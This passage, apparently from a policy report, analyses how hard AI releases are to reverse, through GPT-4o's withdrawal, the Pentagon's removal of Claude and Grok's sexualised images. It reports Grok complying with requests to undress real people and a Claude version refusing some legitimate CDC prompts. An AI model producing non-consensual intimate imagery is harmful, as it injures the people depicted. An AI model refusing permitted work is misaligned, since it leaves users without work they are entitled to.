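| Controlled access only | Severe opportunistic misuse and slow adversaries | −1.46 | 18.3% |
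| Selected defenders first, public later | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from wide defensive use | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | Moderate misuse | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very little misuse | −1.96 | 6.8% |

Controlled access works best when it keeps the model from many casual attackers and when adversaries cannot quickly get around it. Default safeguards are useful even though experts can remove them, because many casual users will not bother. If there is very little misuse to deter, the safeguards mainly hinder legitimate work, and publishing with minimal restrictions is better.

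Giving defenders the model first helps only if they deploy their protections before attackers obtain the capability. Commey assumes that deployment takes just under five months on average. If a comparable open model ends the defenders' head start after four to seven months, the range the AI Security Institute estimated, a representative defender has about a 57% to 77% chance of finishing in time under his formula. This is the most favourable case because it assumes attackers have no other source of the capability. If defenders needed two years on average, the chance would be only about 15% to 25%.

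The percentages in the table depend on inputs that Commey chose for illustration, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he changed the ranges he tested, the share of cases in which controlled access came first varied from 7.7% to 32.3%. Nobody has measured how quickly real attackers and defenders find substitutes, or how many people misuse a model only because it is public.

Commey's model also leaves out learning. The laboratory commits to a policy at the start, and waiting never reveals whether the capability is more or less dangerous than it seemed. The comparison therefore has no separate term for the option value of delay. A regulator who expects to learn something important within a few months would have to add that value to the cost of publishing, which would favour controlled access or a longer period for defenders.

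## GPT-4o: withdrawing a chatbot from attached users

Unlike Kimi K3, GPT-4o was a hosted model, so OpenAI could withdraw it at any time. The company first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, but users protested so strongly that OpenAI agreed the next day to bring it back. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months later, despite more protests.

### Removed, restored and retired

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period, and the older models disappeared from a consumer's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine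 how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o while users were cancelling subscriptions, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman admitting that suddenly removing models people relied on for work "was a mistake". He also thought that some users were more attached to particular models than people had been to earlier kinds of technology.

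On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o in August 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said that newer models had more personality and that users could choose a "Friendly" style or adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

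Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Everyone else's old conversations continued with a newer model. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but Wu notes that OpenAI removed the version closest to ChatGPT's on 17 February and left only older ones.

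The 0.1% figure may understate the number of attached users, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers and people on the free plan could not choose it. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure also does not measure how much the model mattered to them, and anyone who still selected it six months after losing it as the default was probably more attached than most.

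OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure, although Wu points out that the company had earlier listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The episode is therefore better evidence of the harms of withdrawing a chatbot than of the benefits.

### How attachment makes correction expensive

Attachment creates Collingridge's dilemma within a single product, because by the time there is good evidence that long-term use of a chatbot is harmful, many people are already long-term users.

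In the worked example, society loses 50 overall if the company leaves a harmful product in use for the second period, and dependent users lose *c* if the company withdraws it. Once *c* is above 50, leaving the product in use does less damage, and the release is worth 2, the same as if nobody could withdraw it. Strong enough dependence can therefore make a hosted model as irreversible in practice as open weights. If *c* is between about 33 and 50, the company should withdraw the harmful product, but it would have done better to delay the release until it learned whether the product was harmful.

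The example covers only two periods, which exaggerates the case for leaving a harmful product in place. Grief usually fades, but harm from continued use may go on for years. A withdrawal can be right over five years but look like a mistake over the next three months, so a provider focused on the next quarter has a reason to keep postponing it.

Continued use and sudden loss also harm the same people. When the government shut down Fable 5, it burdened customers mainly to protect other people from cyberattacks. A company that withdraws a companion to protect its users burdens those same users, and they may reasonably object that the choice is theirs.

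*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the protest hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user complained of losing GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business. Posts that described OpenAI as taking away users' choice were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of the protesters' reasons than of what ChatGPT's users in general thought.

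Wu's larger collection also covers the retirement. It contains 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate substitute. Only about 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

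The August protest brought GPT-4o back, but the louder protest in February did not prevent its retirement. The most likely explanation is that the August removal affected far more people at once, including many who only needed time to change how they worked. By February most of them had moved on. Whether or not OpenAI planned it, the temporary return made the withdrawal gradual and left fewer users to disappoint. That made the retirement easier for OpenAI, but not necessarily less painful for the users who remained.

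### What happens to people who lose a chatbot

The earliest large example is Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexually inappropriate content. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts in Replika's Reddit communities before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 in total to 63, or from 0.13% of all posts to 0.65%. Those are small numbers from people who chose to post, but in a hand-checked sample of posts about serious mental-health problems, nearly all of those describing the writer's own struggles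 blamed the changes to Replika.

In March Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February restore the old version. It kept the restriction for newer users, who had no relationship with the old version to lose.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the idea of an option to revert. They randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that made their companion cold towards them or one that left it unchanged. Among people who imagined a cold companion, expected mourning on a 100-point scale averaged 51 without the option and 39 with it. The average was 16 among people who had the option and imagined an unchanged companion, so the option removed only part of the distress. And if a company changed a chatbot because it was harming people, letting them restore the old version would restore the harm.

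*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 cases in which a company changed or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship, including the August 2025 removal of GPT-4o. Companies made half of the changes at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. In 20 of the 30 cases the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version.

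For 19 of these events, they used automated classifiers to look for signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. On average, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10% and stress by 6%. Suicidal expression rose by about 11%, though the 95% interval includes no change. Practical help seemed to matter, because without it the odds of a post expressing loneliness initially rose about 49% more, although the difference then shrank. Lack of warning made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which forewarning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among strongly attached people.

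These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary change, because the study included most events short of a complete loss of access only if users had visibly objected. The figures also describe what communities wrote, not how individuals fared. Wu's posts about the February retirement have the same limitation, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI's 15 days of notice and new style settings made the loss easier to bear.

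Some people respond to a loss by looking for a substitute. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, its users tried to recreate their companions on other platforms, according to an earlier study that Do and colleagues describe. A substitute may be worse than the original, as it was for some people who turned to heroin after OxyContin's maker reformulated the painkiller.

### Whether dependence is a harm at all

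Distress at losing something does not show that it was bad for you, since people also depend on their glasses and grieve for their friends. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users rated their relationship with the chatbot as closer than their relationship with a close human friend, and earlier studies cited in the paper found that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness. On this view, withdrawing a chatbot because people depend on it is a mistake, since their dependence may show how much it helps them.

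To test this, researchers would have to compare attached users' lives while they had the chatbot with their lives after they had adjusted to its absence. No study has done exactly this, but several come close.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of GPT-4o by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use the model for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The coefficient for daily time was 0.10 for dependence, on a scale of 1 to 5, and 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale of 1 to 4.

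But the researchers did not assign how long people talked to the chatbot, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot caused the drop. The randomised comparison of topics is more informative. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than freely chosen ones but less emotional dependence, so loneliness and dependence do not always rise together. A rule that stopped chatbots from discussing feelings might therefore do little to prevent dependence.

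Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered again. The effect was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how much they used AI each day. Neither their emotional state nor their wider psychological well-being changed significantly during the block.

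This is the best evidence that reliance on a chatbot can have a downside its users don't notice, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of people like the GPT-4o protesters. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. Participants also knew they would get access back.

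*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has a more relevant group but a weaker design. It reports on 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But the study did not assign anyone to keep or give up their companion, so changes in people's lives could have caused both the companionship and the lower well-being.

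The evidence therefore gives some reason to worry about heavy or prolonged use, but it does not yet show whether the people who would suffer most from a withdrawal are harmfully dependent on the model or helped by relying on it. OpenAI could have learned a great deal about this from the February retirement. Since participants would all have lost GPT-4o anyway, OpenAI could have removed it from randomly chosen groups on different dates and surveyed those who agreed to take part. Researchers could then have compared attached users who still had the model with others who had lost it two months earlier.

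### Rules that act before attachment forms

In October 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and the legal pressure that followed, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November. It first limited them to two hours a day. The ban took open-ended chat away from teenagers who already used it, and Do and colleagues report that some users found the loss highly distressing. A 13-year-old who discovered Character.AI in 2026 had no such access to lose. An age limit therefore causes the most distress when it begins, and a company that introduces one at launch avoids most of that distress.

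New York has chosen to ban certain chatbot features for minors instead of banning their access to chatbots. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in chatbots' conversations with under-18s from 1 January 2027, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The banned features include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*) and pretending to be a friend (Yanes, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026). Companies will have to check users' ages, offer a way to do so without government identification, and delete the age data afterwards. The ban also covers anyone whose age the company has not checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New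 York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

This is a narrow bright-line ban. A child can still ask a chatbot for homework help, but the company is not allowed to design it to act like a friend. The ban gives up fewer benefits than Character.AI's age limit, but it may also prevent less harm, since Fang and colleagues found that heavy users became more dependent when they discussed non-personal topics.

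California relies more on mitigation. Laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 require developers to assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The package also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). A time limit makes sense if more use causes more harm, but researchers have so far shown only a correlation.

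Option value supports acting early for children despite this uncertainty. A teenager who has never had an AI companion can start at 18, but one who has relied on a companion for years may find it very hard to stop. Acting early means some lonely teenagers will go without something that might have helped them. Waiting for proof of harm would avoid this, but more children would become attached in the meantime.

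The argument is weaker for adults, who have a stronger claim to decide for themselves. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it was developing a version of ChatGPT for over-18s on the principle of "treating adults like adults". A provider could still make later withdrawal easier without restricting what adults do, for instance by announcing a model's retirement date at launch and letting users export their conversations from the start.

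## Claude in the US military: removing a system that work depends on

Organisations can also come to depend on an AI model, because they build software and procedures around it. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. The department needed about a month longer.

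### From contract to ban

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over the ban. The government cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Air Force Times reports that Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. Claude was also part of Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn describes Claude as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to weapons.

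In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, excluding it from sensitive military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin observed that invoking the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

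Anthropic refused, and Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, which set a deadline of 1 September.

Anthropic had much less control over these copies of Claude than over an ordinary hosted model. After supplying the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see prompts, change the model or shut it down. Judge Lin found that the government had no evidence to the contrary. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Only the military and its contractors could take Claude out of use, and they also faced the obstacles to doing so.

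### Why removal took months

Replacing the model itself is quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine said it would take minutes. Some civilian agencies also cut off access quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed them within a week. But the Department of Health and Human Services was still finding out what relied on Claude after the order to stop using it. On 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

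A replacement model needs approval before anyone can use it on a classified network. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and check how it responds to realistic prompts. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor expected it to take months. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products the military was using in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

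Engineers then have to rebuild what they designed around the old model. Maven used prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir had to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Other developers risked losing the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Meanwhile, some staff went back to doing this kind of work by hand in Microsoft Excel.

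People also have to learn what mistakes the new model makes. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to machines, worries that the risk of it rises slightly after a switch. Staff keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The heaviest users have the most to relearn, because they had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

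Some users delayed on purpose. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to phase Claude out slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors debated whether to switch fully to a competitor or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Delaying was reasonable for each of them, because the work of replacing Claude would be wasted if the ban ended. Option value applies here too, but the step worth delaying is the withdrawal. If every office waits for a reversal, though, the organisation will miss its deadline.

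### What had happened by the deadline and after it

On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said that about 90% of the move was complete and the rest would be finished by the end of the month. He added that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the military had replaced Claude with no operational impact. The Pentagon was by then using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

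If Michael is right, Maven changed models in well under six months, despite the workflows that depended on Claude. Saunders's estimate was therefore too high for Maven, although the Pentagon may have sped up its usual approvals. The estimate of minutes was accurate only for installing the model.

The money spent and work lost in the move are harder to estimate, because nobody has published an independent figure for either. Michael had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir sells the platform on which customers switch models, so both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In March, by contrast, an IT contractor had called Claude the best model and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers. Both accounts could be true, since competing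 models had half a year to improve. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to features missing from the military's unclassified platform, such as the ability to build agents, rather than to the replacement models.

The courts did not stop the removal. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. Judge Lin suspended one designation in the spring and struck it down on 27 August, along with Trump's government-wide ban, because she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But she left the Pentagon free to choose its own suppliers. The federal appeals court in Washington, which had jurisdiction over the other designation, refused to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Defense News'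 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November.

Delaying the removal of Claude helped civilian offices more than military ones. Lin's early order restored the civilian offices' access, and Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that in September Anthropic extended its $1-per-user offer for federal agencies to the end of October.

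### A costly withdrawal and a lasting harm

The difficulty of removing Claude does not show that Claude was doing harm. Michael originally justified the designation by arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. The government later backed away from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court majority still worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic could not have switched the model off remotely, but a model can refuse requests because of its training. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

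Any such danger from Claude ended once the military stopped using it, although the replacements could refuse requests too. The withdrawal caused large but mostly temporary disruption. However, decisions that officials made with Claude's help, including during operations in Iran, may have lasting effects that changing suppliers cannot reverse.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much easier to stop, but its harm lasted for years. It began as a pilot in 2015 and went national in 2016, using automation but no machine learning to claim back welfare payments. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The system would treat the A$26,000 total as A$1,000 in every fortnight, and could demand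 repayment of benefits the person had claimed correctly.

In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. Officials could go back to asking for evidence of what people had earned. By then the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million for compensation and legal costs.

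Refunds did not repair all the harm. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In September 2025, almost six years after conceding that the method was unlawful, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

A simple, easily replaced program can therefore do more lasting damage than a model that takes months to remove. The two problems also need different precautions. Robodebt needed a check before the first notice went out. Officials could have done that check without first seeing the scheme in use, because government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit social security law. A rule against claiming a debt without evidence of fortnightly earnings would have prevented the harm and still let officials use computers to choose which cases to examine.

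### What a fallback can and cannot do

The Pentagon could have foreseen most of its switching costs and prepared for them. Michael himself said that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The department could have certified a second company's model while it was still using Claude, and had some staff do real work with it. Palantir could have tested Maven's prompts on both models. Such tests need repeating, because a fallback that worked a year ago may not work after workflows change. The same precautions would have helped customers who lost Claude Fable 5 without notice in June.

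In the worked example, waiting is worth 7 and a release that can be fully withdrawn is worth 17 − 0.3*c*, where *c* is the harm to dependent users. If *c* is 40, release is worth only 5, so it is better to wait. Suppose that maintaining a tested fallback reduces *c* to 10 but subtracts 2 from the value of release. Release is then worth 17 − 3 − 2 = 12, which is better than waiting. The fallback increases the value of release if the amount it subtracts is less than 0.3 times the reduction in *c*. Dependence alone is therefore a weak reason for a ban when deployers can prepare a replacement at reasonable cost. A regulator could allow the deployment on condition that the deployer maintains a fallback and shows that it works.

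A fallback cannot prevent harm that happens before anyone can react. Robodebt is closer to this kind of case. The government had another way to check earnings all along, but that did not help people who had already received demands for repayment.

A second AI supplier does not help if the problem is with AI itself. The Pentagon stopped using one company's model but went on using AI for the same work, so its experience is little evidence of how hard it would be to give up AI altogether. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If he is right, a military that wanted to return to manual planning would need a large trained staff that it may no longer have. Having several AI suppliers does not reduce the risk of getting stuck that Acemoglu and Lensman describe, and may increase that risk by making AI safer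 to rely on from day to day. An organisation that wants to be able to stop using AI has to keep practising the work without it, which takes up some of the time that AI saves.

The two uses that Anthropic refused to allow are a separate matter, because having other models in reserve doesn't let the military reverse a mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's refusal was a bright-line ban, but it bound only Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. To prevent either use, a legislature would have to ban it regardless of which model the military chose.

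## Grok's sexualised images: outputs that remain after the tool is restricted

At the end of December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI. When users address Grok in a public thread, it posts its answer there. xAI hosted the model and could have switched off image editing at any time, but X did not restrict the feature until 11 days after launch. By then Grok had made an estimated three million sexualised images.

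### From launch to restriction

X introduced the feature for altering real photographs on 29 December, according to The Independent. Users could have Grok remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it added technical barriers against undressing real people. These barriers applied on X, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app was apparently still undressing people.

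The estimate of three million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over the 11 days, and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because that count is so small, sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

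The larger figure depends on what is counted and hardly at all on sampling error. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center used AI to help classify the images and did not assess whether the people shown had consented. The New York Times (2026) used a different method, running two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find images of women and the other to find sexual ones. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, which is close to the Center's figure of almost two million in 11 days.

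The restrictions did not stop the abuse. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled Grok's public replies on X between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3.05% of the conversations, or 2.94% excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

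The 3% and 65% figures do not show that the restrictions worked well, because the Center counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only confirmed requests for intimate images of real people. Fontana and colleagues also have no data from before the restrictions, so they cannot tell whether the abuse fell. They do show that the abuse was hard to filter, because three quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of change, such as a new outfit and a different pose, and many of these requests look harmless without the photograph they refer to.

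Regulators quickly began investigating X but have been slow to reach decisions. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January, and the European Commission began a formal investigation early in the year. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that Ofcom called X's changes a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept its case open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it still had no findings in October. By then it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. X had also fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see pornography, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

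### Why the images outlast the tool

Making and publishing a fake nude of a real person used to take four steps, according to Fontana and colleagues: finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. Grok combined them in a single public reply, so there was no time for the user to reconsider or a moderator to step in before the image was published. Anyone who saw the post could save the image or upload it to another site, and X cannot control those copies.

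Victims usually have to find the copies themselves. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for this kind of material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Search engines still listed pages under the names of 37 members, although the content might have been deleted or never have existed, and listed pages on defunct domains for 26 members. The images did not necessarily come from Grok, but the findings show that a politician's name can remain linked to pornography in search results even after a successful takedown.

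Deletion also comes too late once people have seen the picture. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, in which the harms included isolation and broken relationships as well as immediate distress.

The first copy of a sexualised image does serious harm that nobody can undo. Removing the image early still limits further harm, because a picture seen by ten people usually does less damage than one seen by ten thousand.

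### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid report from the victim and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal requirement took effect on 19 May 2026, four months after X restricted Grok.

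There is little public evidence yet on how well platforms comply. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of X that gives some reason to think a legal deadline could help. Over three weeks, X removed none of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those they reported for breach of copyright. X could evidently act fast, and copyright law already gave it a reason to. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that a June 2026 investigation found such images still hosted on Grok's platform. That does not by itself show a breach of the removal duty, which applies only once someone has reported an image.

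The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on victims reporting images. At the Center's estimated rate of about 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have made roughly 550,000 more in the 48 hours a platform has to deal with one reported image. Victims have to report a picture separately on each site where they find it, and they cannot report pictures they never find.

The Act also does not cover much of the supply of these images. *It Takes a Forum (2026)*, a study of the online communities that make them, found that users knew the law applied only to platforms and people who share images. Users who taught others to make the images, or requested them, continued to do so.

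In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) studied three sites after the House of Representatives passed the Act and MrDeepFakes, a large site for such material, shut down soon afterwards. The three sites produced at least as much content as the researchers predicted they would have without these events. The study can't separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, which probably sent some users to the remaining sites. It also covers a period before the 48-hour duty existed, so it provides evidence about deterrence but little evidence about removal.

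### Banning the tools

The European Union has gone further and banned the systems that make the images. The Council, which represents national governments, added the ban in March 2026 to the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, and the Parliament put forward its own version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lawmakers had been pushing for a ban since the Grok scandal, and the Parliament refused to agree to the amendments without one, as The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports. The ban joined the Act's list of prohibited practices and has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

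The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the rule in two cases:

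- It offers a system intended to make such material.
- It offers a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The rule for those who use a system is narrower, and applies only if they use it for the purpose of making the material.

Only the first case is a bright-line ban. The second is closer to compulsory mitigation, because a company may offer a powerful image editor if its safeguards are good enough, and a regulator must judge each system separately. Grok in early January would probably have fallen under the second case, at least for the nude images. xAI had not built Grok mainly to undress people, but the results were easy to foresee and users could produce them repeatedly.

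British law has mainly targeted the people who make the images and the platforms that carry them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create, or ask someone else to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. According to Shultz and colleagues, platforms must remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop such images from spreading.

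The UK's Online Safety Act treats an AI image posted on a platform like any other post, but it does not cover every chatbot. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Act does not apply to a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography.

In January 2026 the British government also promised to criminalise supplying tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. Because the offence depends on what a tool is designed for, it suits a website that advertises undressing people in photos, but it probably wouldn't cover Grok. The EU's second case does cover tools like Grok, but its standard is vaguer.

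### Whether a ban is justified here

In the worked example, a release that the company could fully withdraw was still worth less than no release if the harm came before anyone could react. The case against releasing a website built to undress people in images is much clearer. The product in the example was useful and probably harmless, while a nudifier has little legitimate benefit and does harm whenever it works as advertised on someone who has not consented. Regulators already know it is dangerous, so nothing they could learn from a trial would justify the harm to its victims.

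Some people want such images of themselves, and the EU rule lets a provider serve them if it reliably collects the consent of the person shown. These people appear to be a small minority. In the sample from X, users presented themselves as the person pictured in under 4% of the confirmed cases, though Fontana and colleagues could not verify their identities.

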